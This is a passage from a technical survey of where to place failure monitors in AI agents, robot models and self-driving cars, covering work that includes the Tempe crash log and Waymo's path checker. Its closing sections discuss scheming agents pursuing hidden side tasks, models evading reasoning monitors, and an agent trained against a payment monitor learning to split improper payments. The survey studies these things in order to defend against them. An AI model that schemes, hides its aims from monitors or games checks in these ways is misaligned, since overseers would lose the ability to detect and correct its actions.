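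Guessing where a fault lies from step position alone can be hard to beat. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 143 real agent traces in which people had marked the faults. Always choosing the middle step was right in 10% of the information-retrieval runs and 3% of the coding runs. GPT-4o, which received each step's name, status and attributes, came within two steps of the fault in 18% of runs but never identified the exact step. *VERSE* (2026) reports a better result on 208 failed coding runs. Its first choice matched a step that people had flagged 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a random choice. It identified the kind of failure much more reliably than the location.

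Some methods improve accuracy by having the model read less. The filter in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removes steps unlikely to have caused the failure before an existing method examines the rest, which raised that method's step accuracy by 8.1 points to 50.0%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses the boundaries between agents to decide what to read. Its program works backwards from the final answer, following handoffs between agents, as well as numbers or phrases that recur in different steps. A language model then reads the selected steps in detail and a brief outline of the others.

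In four comparisons on two benchmarks, one with runs averaging 156 steps, CoLFA found the right step 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more often than the best rival and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. The record of handoffs was evidently a good guide to which steps could be skipped, though it improved accuracy only slightly. Other parts of the method may also have contributed, since CoLFA keeps every step by the agent that gave the final answer, whether or not a handoff leads to that step.

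### Testing blame by running the system again

All these methods judge causes mainly by reading logs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for instance, defines the decisive step as one whose correction would have reversed the outcome, but its language model only estimates from the log whether that would have happened. In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argued in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this isn't enough, because a reader of a finished transcript can't distinguish an event that caused the failure from one that merely came before it.

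One proposed test is to stop the system partway through, change only the part of its history suspected of causing the failure, and let it continue. This applies the reasoning behind activation patching to a whole agent and its surroundings. An experiment reported alongside this proposal moved identical false statements between a model's own earlier reasoning and messages from users or tools. The rate at which the model openly corrected the statements changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. The apparent sender can therefore matter as much as the words, and a log of the words alone would omit it.

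TraceElephant's re-running method proposes up to three suspicious steps. For each one, it replays the task up to that step, changes the step's input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checks only the next three steps, because later random variation would obscure the effect. The method therefore tests whether the agent's behaviour improves over those three steps, but not whether the task would have succeeded. It found the step labelled as the mistake in only about six more of the 220 runs than reading alone did. People had also assigned those labels by reading, so a re-run could identify the real cause and still be marked wrong.

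Re-running an agent from a saved snapshot may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 simulated tasks partway through and resumed them, using a fixed program in place of a language model and tools that sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 tasks when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference.

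An experimenter who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was exact. An experimenter can catch this error by resuming some runs without changes and comparing them with the original. The experiment with planted retrieval faults also lacked this control. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, the differences never affected the final score, but nobody has measured how much they would matter if a language model were making the decisions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reports of how closely replays matched the original runs for any of the re-running methods they reviewed.

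### The claim that systems fail between components

Boundary logs would be the natural place to look for failures if most failures began at boundaries. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul and Nandy (2026) write that composite systems "fail at boundaries between components, not within them". They sorted 150 incident reports from open-source projects and companies into 23 types of failure in five categories: retrieval, generation, tools, orchestration and integration.

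The classification doesn't support such a strong claim. Paul and Nandy don't count how many incidents began at a boundary and how many began inside a component, and at least the retrieval and generation categories seem to include faults within one component. They attribute the largest share of silent failures to mismatches of meaning between components. But silent failures are by definition those that component alarms missed, so counting only these would exaggerate the share that occurs at boundaries.

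The main example is a retrieval system whose accuracy score fell from 0.82 to 0.59 without anyone noticing for 11 days. Rebuilding the search index had changed how the system scaled its vectors, and the retriever began sending irrelevant documents. The dashboards showed nothing wrong because they tracked only delays and error rates. Anyone comparing the documents with the question at the boundary would have spotted the failure, but its cause was in the retriever's index. A test of whether the retriever still found relevant documents would also have caught it.

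Pakhomov and Nijkamp encountered a similar counting problem in a benchmark of attacks on agents. Replies from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the first figure doesn't show that these replies are especially dangerous. Likewise, the share of incidents at boundaries is hard to interpret without knowing how many opportunities for failure there were at boundaries and inside components.

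TraceElephant also can't show whether failures start inside components or in the messages between them, because its annotators had to assign every failure to a component. Components that browse the web, process files or edit code accounted for about half or more of the failures, and planners and orchestrators for 18% to 29%. Some of those failures may have started with a misleading message that a component should have checked.

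Checks at boundaries could still be worthwhile if faults start elsewhere. The effectiveness figures come from experiments with deliberately introduced faults, according to the abstract of *Compound AI System Reliability*. In the results on the slides, enforcing a fixed message format reduced boundary failures by 92%, and checks on the meaning of messages caught 81% of silent problems between components. The slides don't include the number of trials or a comparison with similar effort spent on checks inside components.

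### The perception log from the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash, including how the perception system had labelled the woman and the path the car had predicted for her. All but the first label came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

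| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
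| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system never labelled her as a pedestrian, but the way it handled changes of label was the more consequential problem. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the car normally predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that went with its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle or bicycle. After each change of label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the car expected it to stay where it was.

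The car therefore kept predicting that the woman would stand still or travel along the next lane. Its sensors had detected her moving steadily across the road, but path prediction did not use that information. The data-processing inequality implies that no improvement to the later stages could have recovered her direction from a single position and a label.

Any one of these records, with an object, a plausible class and a path that missed the car, might have looked reasonable to an inspector. The problem was visible only in the sequence, where the object's label changed from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle within three seconds. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. A check for unstable labels might have raised an alarm, but one crash isn't enough to tell how often that check would raise false alarms.

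The log also covers only part of what caused the accident. When the car identified the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. It then began to slow only gradually, because it was designed not to brake hard when that would reduce the severity of a collision without preventing it. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before impact and steered 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 3.5 seconds of the first detection.

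Investigators needed the cabin video, phone records, interviews and documents about Uber's safety management to establish these facts. They concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of a system with known limitations. Within the software, perception assigned the wrong labels, path prediction discarded the history, and the designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The crash could reasonably count as a boundary failure or as a failure within components.

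Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. At the NTSB's request, the company ran the crash data through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was the kind of executed test that Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for, but it changed many things at once. The new software labelled the pedestrian correctly, so the simulation couldn't show whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough with the old, unstable labels.

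### Waymo's object record and path checker

Waymo's modules pass each other learned vectors along with a compact, readable record of objects and road elements. In its December 2025 account, Waymo describes one module that combines camera, lidar and radar data and another that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed a third module, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Waymo trains all three modules together.

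Waymo uses the object record to check the car's decisions as it drives, to run simulations efficiently and to give the model feedback in training. The record also lets engineers test one module at a time. If they know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether the perception module listed them all, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains, but this test does not cover the vectors.

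Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes a separate AI-based layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks one of these or risks a collision. Waymo considers it essential because engineers can't easily see how a network reaches its decisions when it turns camera images directly into steering commands.

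The August post calls the layer independent, but the December post says the World Decoder outputs signals for checking paths. If the layer relies on those signals, the World Decoder both proposes a path and supplies some of the evidence for judging it. If it misses a pedestrian, both the path and the check could be wrong. In Tempe, a checker that used the car's own predictions of the pedestrian's path would have found no conflict until about 1.5 seconds before impact. Waymo's posts don't specify how much information the layer gets from other sources or how often it rejects a path, so its independence is hard to assess from outside.

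### The case for end-to-end driving

Tesla and Wayve, a British start-up, favour a single network for the whole driving task. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, has said the company used to prefer separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but found it very hard to write human values into code. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes the older method as dividing driving into components and designing most of them by hand. Wayve argues that one network trained on the entire task adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. Both companies also expect simple designs to benefit most from extra data and computing power.

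Elluswamy concedes that modules help engineers find faults. The objection is that hand-designed messages leave out things a driver needs, and Waymo largely agrees. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. For that reason, Waymo's modules exchange learned vectors, and Waymo too trains them end to end. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network and doesn't rule out modules within it.

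The companies may therefore differ less than their marketing suggests. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", which Understanding AI cautiously compares to Waymo's perception module. They disagree most clearly over whether a car needs a readable record and a separate check before it can carry passengers without a driver. Even when a car keeps a readable record, its planner may not use it, as in PARA-Drive, and Waymo has not reported how much its World Decoder relies on the record Waymo keeps.

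Each company has a financial reason to defend its design. As Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes, the safety standards that Waymo recommends would favour a company with 15 years of testing. Wayve raised $1 billion while saying that it builds foundation models for driving, and investors have rewarded Tesla for a similar story. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale at which it operates, but the article gives no test results.

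Waymo also cites its road record, reporting in December 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers in the areas where it operates. This is evidence that the whole service is safe, but it doesn't show how much the object record or the path checker contributes, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and the company tests its software extensively in simulation. Tesla relies on cameras alone, so a difference in crash rates between the two companies would reflect their sensors and operating conditions as well as their architectures. To measure the effects of the object record and the path checker, engineers would have to run the same model through the same simulated traffic with and without each one. Waymo has a simulator in which other vehicles respond to the car, but it doesn't report such a comparison in either of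 its posts.

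## Comparisons of monitors placed at different points

A fair comparison of monitors at different points holds their false alarm rates equal, because a monitor that raises the alarm constantly will catch every failure but be useless.

### Alarms when faults are rare

Suppose 10,000 messages cross a boundary in a day and 10 of them are faulty. A monitor catches 90% of the faulty messages and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. That gives 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only 9 of about 109 alarms point to a real fault. If a share p of messages is faulty, and the monitor flags a share c of the faulty messages and a share f of the sound ones, the share of alarms that are true is

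$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

Here about 8% of alarms indicate a real fault. Catching all ten faults would raise that share only to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. When faults are rare, reducing false alarms usually raises the share more than catching the last few faults does.

Many studies score monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so it is suitable for comparing monitoring points, but it doesn't show how many alarms would be false in everyday use.

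### Inside and outside a robot

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, compared monitors that read π0.5's camera images, its internal activations or its planned movements. Their own monitor is a linear probe on the activations that estimates how much of the task remains. They trained it only on successful attempts, labelling each moment t of an attempt of length T with 1 − t/T. During a new attempt, the alarm score is

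$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

where ζ̂ is the probe's estimate and μ is the average length of a successful attempt. If the probe estimates that 70% of the task remains when a normal attempt would have 40% left, the score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind.

The researchers tested the monitors on 600 simulated attempts at six tasks. Half of the attempts failed. The table gives AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones, and for telling the moments after a failure from other moments. For the last column, they trained each monitor on three of the tasks and tested it on the other three.

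| Monitor | Signal | Attempts | Moments | Attempts at new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, image version | camera images | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| FIPER, image version | camera images | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| FIPER, action version | planned movements | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| FAIL-Detect, activation version | activations | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| SAFE-MLP | activations | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
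| Progress probe | activations | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | camera images | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |

On familiar tasks, monitors that read activations had only a small advantage over those that read images, and the image monitors were better than the progress probe at identifying the moments after a failure. On new tasks, the image monitors did much worse, while the progress probe held up. The detection method can matter as much as the monitor's placement. FAIL-Detect's activation version read the same activations as the probe but did worst of all on new tasks. It flags anything unlike past successes, so it probably treated the novelty of the task as a sign of failure.

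SAFE-MLP and the fine-tuned Robometer also had an advantage in training, since both learned from 300 failed attempts as well as 300 successful ones. Robometer is an outside image-language model with 4 billion parameters that judges progress from video. Before fine-tuning, it scored 0.78 on whole attempts. The progress probe's clearest advantage over Robometer is speed. The probe reuses activations that π0.5 has already computed and takes 0.026 milliseconds per judgement, compared with about 550 for Robometer.

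However, the probe was slow to detect failures. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it had caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end. Half the test attempts were failures, so about 93% of alarms at those final rates would be true. If a robot failed once in a hundred attempts, only about 11% of alarms would be true at the same rates.

Tests on a physical arm produced no clear winner. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 for the probe over six tasks, ahead of every other monitor, but the plain mean of the six task scores is 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect's activation version. The probe scored 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, far worse than guessing, but 0.84 on the same task when its training had left that task out. Such swings are not surprising with only 20 attempts per task.

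These results don't show whether the boundary between the language model and the action expert is a good place for a monitor. The probe reads activations from π0.5's image-language part, averaged over all tokens, and the paper doesn't specify the layer. The researchers also didn't test the action expert. Nobody has yet compared a progress probe in the narrow band at layers 14 to 16 with one elsewhere in the model. Much of the signal is also present in PaliGemma, the image-language model from which π0.5 was built. When the researchers compared the two models, the same kind of probe scored 0.88 on PaliGemma's activations and 0.93 on π0.5's.

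### Checking a movement before the robot makes it

A monitor at the last boundary, between the action expert and the motors, can examine a movement before it happens. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor, ReAP, with two parts. A detector uses its own image network to estimate the risk of failure from the current camera images. A predictor uses the images and the proposed movement to predict how the detector's internal description of the scene will change, and the detector then scores the predicted description. ReAP raises an alarm if the score for either the current or the predicted scene exceeds its threshold.

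To reward early warnings without rewarding constant alarms, the researchers used a time-weighted score:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i \in \text{caught}}\left(1-\frac{t_i}{T_i}\right) + \frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N_{\text{succ}}}\right)$$

Here t_i is the time of the first alarm in failed attempt i, T_i is the attempt's length, and N_quiet is the number of successful attempts without an alarm. The table gives results for π0.5 on eight simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. The alarm column gives the average fraction of a failed attempt that had passed before the first alarm, counting a missed failure as 1.

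| Monitor | Signal | Balanced accuracy | First alarm | Time-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | action generation | 56.0% | 0.31 | 0.513 |
| SAFE-MLP | action expert's activations | 66.8% | 0.61 | 0.589 |
| FIPER | images and action uncertainty | 81.5% | 0.49 | 0.645 |
| ReAP detector | images | 79.5% | 0.36 | 0.689 |
| ReAP predictor | images and proposed movement | 79.2% | 0.34 | 0.695 |
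| ReAP combined | images and proposed movement | 78.5% | 0.31 | 0.701 |

Diff-DAgger's early alarms were of little use because its accuracy was close to chance. The combined ReAP monitor warned as early and was far more accurate, although FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy. SAFE-MLP did poorly here when it read the action expert, but on π0, a related robot model, it was slightly more accurate than ReAP's detector (86.9% compared with 83.8%). Signals beyond the boundary are therefore not always worse than the images.

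Examining the proposed movement added little to what could be detected from the images alone. Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor used the movement at all by replacing it with one from another attempt at the same task. With the robot model OpenVLA, balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so the predictor did use the movement. When retrained with every movement set to zero, the predictor reached only 60%, but this comparison exaggerates the value of the movement, because the image detector scored 74% without it.

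A monitor that reads images and proposed movements can also work with a robot model it wasn't trained on. ReAP's time-weighted score on π0 was 0.746 after training on OpenVLA's attempts, compared with 0.780 after training on π0's own. On OpenVLA, it scored 0.629 after training on π0's attempts, compared with 0.701 after training on OpenVLA's own. A probe on internal vectors would normally need retraining, since another model's vectors have different meanings and often a different length.

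On a two-armed physical robot running π0.5, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, at least as high as any competing monitor's. The detector took about 10 milliseconds per check and didn't have to wait for π0.5. The predictor ran after π0.5 proposed a movement and added about 14 milliseconds. This leaves time to stop the robot, but the researchers only recorded the alarms, so the test doesn't show how many failures would have been prevented by stopping it.

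### Cross-checking a car's sensors

Self-driving cars allow another kind of check because several of their modules describe the same scene. If the radar detector reports an obstacle in the lane and the camera detector reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. A monitor can identify the disagreement from the detectors' outputs alone.

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted a theory from the 1960s about groups of computers that test one another. A system is t-diagnosable if the results of its tests always identify the faulty modules, provided there are no more than t of them. For n modules, this requires

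$$n \ge 2t + 1$$

To identify up to t faulty modules from the tests that modules run on one another, the sound modules must outnumber the faulty ones, which could otherwise agree among themselves. At least t other modules must also test each module. For example, if five modules form a ring and each tests only the next, the results can identify one faulty module but not always two. A third condition rules out certain arrangements of the tests.

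Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, compared the object lists from the camera, lidar and radar detectors and from the module that fuses them in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. For each of the six pairs, they tested whether the two lists contained the same number of objects in the area both covered, whether matched objects were within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether their classes agreed. They ran the system through ten difficult simulated scenes, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle.

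A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed was right 89% of the time about whether the system had a fault. A more complex probabilistic method was right only 77% of the time, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. The probabilistic method was better at locating faults in the object lists, with 96.7% accuracy compared with 89.1% for marking every list involved in a failed test as faulty. But most possible faults are absent at any given moment, so a method can score well by usually reporting no fault, and the probabilistic method missed about a third of the faults that were present.

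In another scene, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it, the camera didn't, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, and for a few metres both the lidar and camera detectors missed it. Their lists therefore matched, so every test passed and the alarm stopped.

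### When a second monitor helps

A second monitor can catch faults that the first one misses. In the example with 10,000 messages, suppose the second monitor is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. If an alarm from either one counts, together they catch an average of 9.9 of the ten faults, but false alarms roughly double to 199. If both must raise the alarm, they catch 8.1 faults and false alarms fall to about one. A fast first monitor could therefore pass its 109 alarms to a slower, independent one, which would examine about 1% of the messages.

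All these gains depend on independence. The probability that both monitors miss a fault is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

If two monitors each miss 10% of problems and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same problem 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if both read an object list that omits a pedestrian, the second will almost certainly miss the pedestrian when the first does, so adding it catches almost nothing new. Similarly, if the same harmless but unusual messages set off both monitors, requiring them to agree still leaves about 100 false alarms.

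Monitors that use different equipment can still fail on the same inputs. Two detectors with different sensors and networks both failed on the deer. ReAP's two parts share an image network and a scoring method, which may be why combining them helped only slightly on π0.5. A separate check such as Waymo's validation layer has the same weakness to the extent that it relies on signals from the module it checks. To measure how much a second monitor adds, engineers have to count how many of the first monitor's misses it catches, because its overall accuracy could be high even if it catches none of them.

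### Errors that change the plan

Many perception errors are harmless. Failing to detect a parked car on the far side of the road may not affect the planned path, but a small error in estimating the speed of an approaching car could cause a crash. A monitor that raised an alarm for every error would stop the vehicle far too often.

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore measured how much an error increases the risk of the current plan. After detecting a fault, their method constructs a plausible corrected scene, such as one that includes the missing car. It then predicts how other road users will move in the scene the car perceived and in the corrected one. The relative risk is

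$$R(\theta) = P(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

where A is the danger of the plan in the perceived scene, B is its danger in the corrected scene, and θ is the acceptable level of danger. A high value means that a plan which looks safe is probably dangerous.

The researchers tested the relative-risk method on 100 simulated scenarios with inserted faults, 24 of which ended in a collision. The best version caught 22 of the collisions, on average 4.7 seconds before impact, and raised false alarms in five of the other 76 scenarios. A method that used the corrected scene to estimate the probability of a collision also caught 22, but only 28% of its alarms were true, compared with 81% for the relative-risk method. This comparison assumes an accurate diagnosis of the perception fault, because the researchers made the corrected scenes by adding small errors to the true ones. If there were a shared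 blind spot, the method would have no corrected scene to evaluate.

Later work shows that the few errors that matter are difficult to catch. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) tested monitors that use weather, lighting and image quality to predict when a detector will miss an object. In about 0.5% of camera frames, the detector made a hazardous miss by overlooking a stopped car ahead. A neural-network monitor caught about 85% of these misses but raised false alarms on 77% of frames. The researchers' own monitor raised false alarms on only 3% of frames but caught none of the hazardous misses. The abstract's claim that this monitor improved safety more than the alternatives therefore doesn't hold for hazardous misses, although the test contained only about a dozen of them.

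*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) extends the cross-checking approach by predicting what the perception modules would output under each possible fault. It also uses the robot's control inputs to distinguish faults. For example, a turn might expose a fault that would go unnoticed while the robot moved straight.

Checks on the plan can catch an error after it has passed through perception. In the recorded drives replayed in *Gating Before Commitment* (2026), a planner followed corrupted lane data and chose a path that crossed the edge of its permitted corridor. A simple check of the corridor's limits caught the error immediately, one planning cycle before a check that compared the path with the car's apparent intention. But simple limits can miss a plan that avoids every collision and still puts the car in a lane from which it can't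 reach its exit. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), conventional safety checks missed such faults in a highway simulator. A monitor that predicted where each command would lead, and rejected unsuitable commands before the car carried them out, increased the share of successful journeys.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a planner's internal vectors improve failure prediction for a monitor that already has the planned path and the car's motion. If those inputs already reveal most failures, access to the vectors may add little. The comparison of robot monitors in *Progress Probes P²* does not include this test, since no monitor there combined activations with images and planned movements.

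### Conflicts that appear after the boundary

Sometimes the message doesn't contain the information a monitor needs. For example, a retriever may send a passage that contradicts what the generator learned in training. A monitor can't detect the contradiction by reading only the passage, because that requires comparing the passage with the generator's stored knowledge.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) introduced ProbeRAG, which looks for such conflicts inside the generator. A language model first splits the retrieved text into single statements, and the system keeps those most similar to the question. As the generator processes each statement, a probe on its internal vectors classifies the statement as agreeing or conflicting with what the generator learned in training. The system marks the conflicting statements, and the researchers fine-tune the generator to attend more to them.

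The researchers trained the probe on pairs of true statements and versions edited to be false. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was right 97% of the time on new examples from the same collection and 82% to 88% of the time on three sets of retrieval questions. In four Qwen models, the vectors for agreeing and conflicting statements generally differed most in the deepest layer tested, but the difference did not increase steadily with depth. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 0.55 at layer 4, 0.23 at layer 8 and 0.66 at layer 32, on a scale from 0 to 1. A monitor in the early layers could therefore miss much of the conflict signal.

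The probe's accuracy affected the answers. On one set of questions, Llama scored 61.7 without a probe, 60.3 with a probe that guessed at random, and 74.4 with the standard probe. The random probe's result shows that marking arbitrary statements doesn't help. Removing the text-splitting step or the attention training hurt performance nearly as much as removing the probe, so the gain depends on all three parts.

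However, the study doesn't compare the probe with a monitor outside the generator. An overseer could ask the generator the question without the retrieved passages, then compare its answer with them. This would reveal some conflicts without access to internal vectors, but it would require running the model again.

A conflict may arise because the generator's knowledge is out of date or because the retriever has found a false page. ProbeRAG handles conflicts by making the generator follow the passage, and the tests give credit for this even when the researchers have deliberately made the passage false. If an attacker had planted the page, this would make the generator more likely to repeat its false claims. For oversight, it would be safer to treat the probe's alarm as a reason to check the source.

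### Tool calls and written reasoning

For a tool-using agent, the obvious boundary message is the tool call, but many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. An agent assigned to tidy a customer database might secretly intend to copy addresses for another purpose. Its command to copy a file may look like an ordinary backup, while its real aim appears in its reasoning.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compares monitors that see only an agent's actions with monitors that also read its reasoning. The tests came from ControlArena, a collection of simulated settings in which an agent may pursue a hidden side task. Access to the reasoning improved detection when the agent's reasoning openly described the side task but its tool calls left no evidence of it. The study still uses action-only monitors as its main method because reasoning may be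 unavailable or may not reflect what drives the agent's behaviour.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for monitoring a model's reasoning where it exists. Models that exploit flaws in their tests or obey instructions hidden in a web page often say so in their reasoning, so a monitor that reads it could catch some misbehaviour that their actions alone don't reveal, and could detect a harmful aim before the agent acts on it. But *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets a demanding condition for relying on this: whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part must appear in the written text in a form the monitor can understand. Some models are reportedly better than others at evading reasoning monitors, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that a model can evade them despite scoring well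 on every measure of reasoning quality.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning could also raise more false alarms. If the agent considers deleting a folder but decides against it, a monitor that reacts to any mention of deletion would raise an alarm, while one that sees only tool calls would not.

A tool-call monitor also can't detect calls that an agent should have made but didn't. If an agent should look up a current price but answers from memory, no message crosses the boundary for the monitor to inspect. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes that read an agent's activations just before it decides whether to call a tool. One probe estimates whether the agent needs a tool, and another estimates how risky the next tool action would be. The system can then allow the action, send it for review or block it. Because the probes run before the decision, they can flag a missing call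 as well as a dangerous one.

### Choosing a place for a monitor

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. It reads each invoice, writes out its reasoning, and calls a payment tool with an account number and an amount. An engineer could put a monitor on the invoice, the reasoning, the payment call or the bank's confirmation.

The payment call is a complete record of the agent's payments only if the agent has no other way to move money. If it can also log in to the bank's website through a browser, the engineer has to remove that access or monitor it too. The invoice is a weaker checkpoint because the agent may also act on emails or on notes it saved earlier.

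Monitors differ in whether the system has to use the text they check. An agent paying a supplier may write in its reasoning that an account number matches the supplier's records, then take the number from somewhere else. An engineer can test for this by changing the number in the reasoning and seeing whether the payment call changes too. If it doesn't, checking that sentence won't protect the payment. A monitor on the payment call doesn't need this test, because the payment tool has to use the account number in the call.

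The payment call has labelled fields, so a monitor there can be a short program that compares the account number with a list of approved suppliers. Checking whether the supplier delivered the goods requires other records. The labels may not cover everything either, since a free-text payment reference field could leak confidential information.

Where a monitor is placed affects whether there is time to act on its findings. The payment software can hold a call until the monitor has finished. The bank's confirmation is better evidence of what happened, but the money may be gone by the time it arrives. People take longer than programs to review a call, and false alarms use up their time. If the monitor produced 109 alarms a day and each took five minutes to investigate, reviewing them would take about nine hours a day.

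Training an agent against a monitor can change the messages the monitor reads. Suppose the monitor flags payments above $10,000 and the developers train the agent to avoid alarms. The agent might learn to stop making improper payments, or it might learn to split them into smaller ones, and the number of alarms would fall either way. To tell the difference, the developers need a second check that isn't used in training, such as a regular comparison of total payments with approved invoices. They should also retest the monitor after any other retraining, because the agent's messages could change unintentionally, much as Chameleon stopped relying on its end-of-image token after a short round of training.
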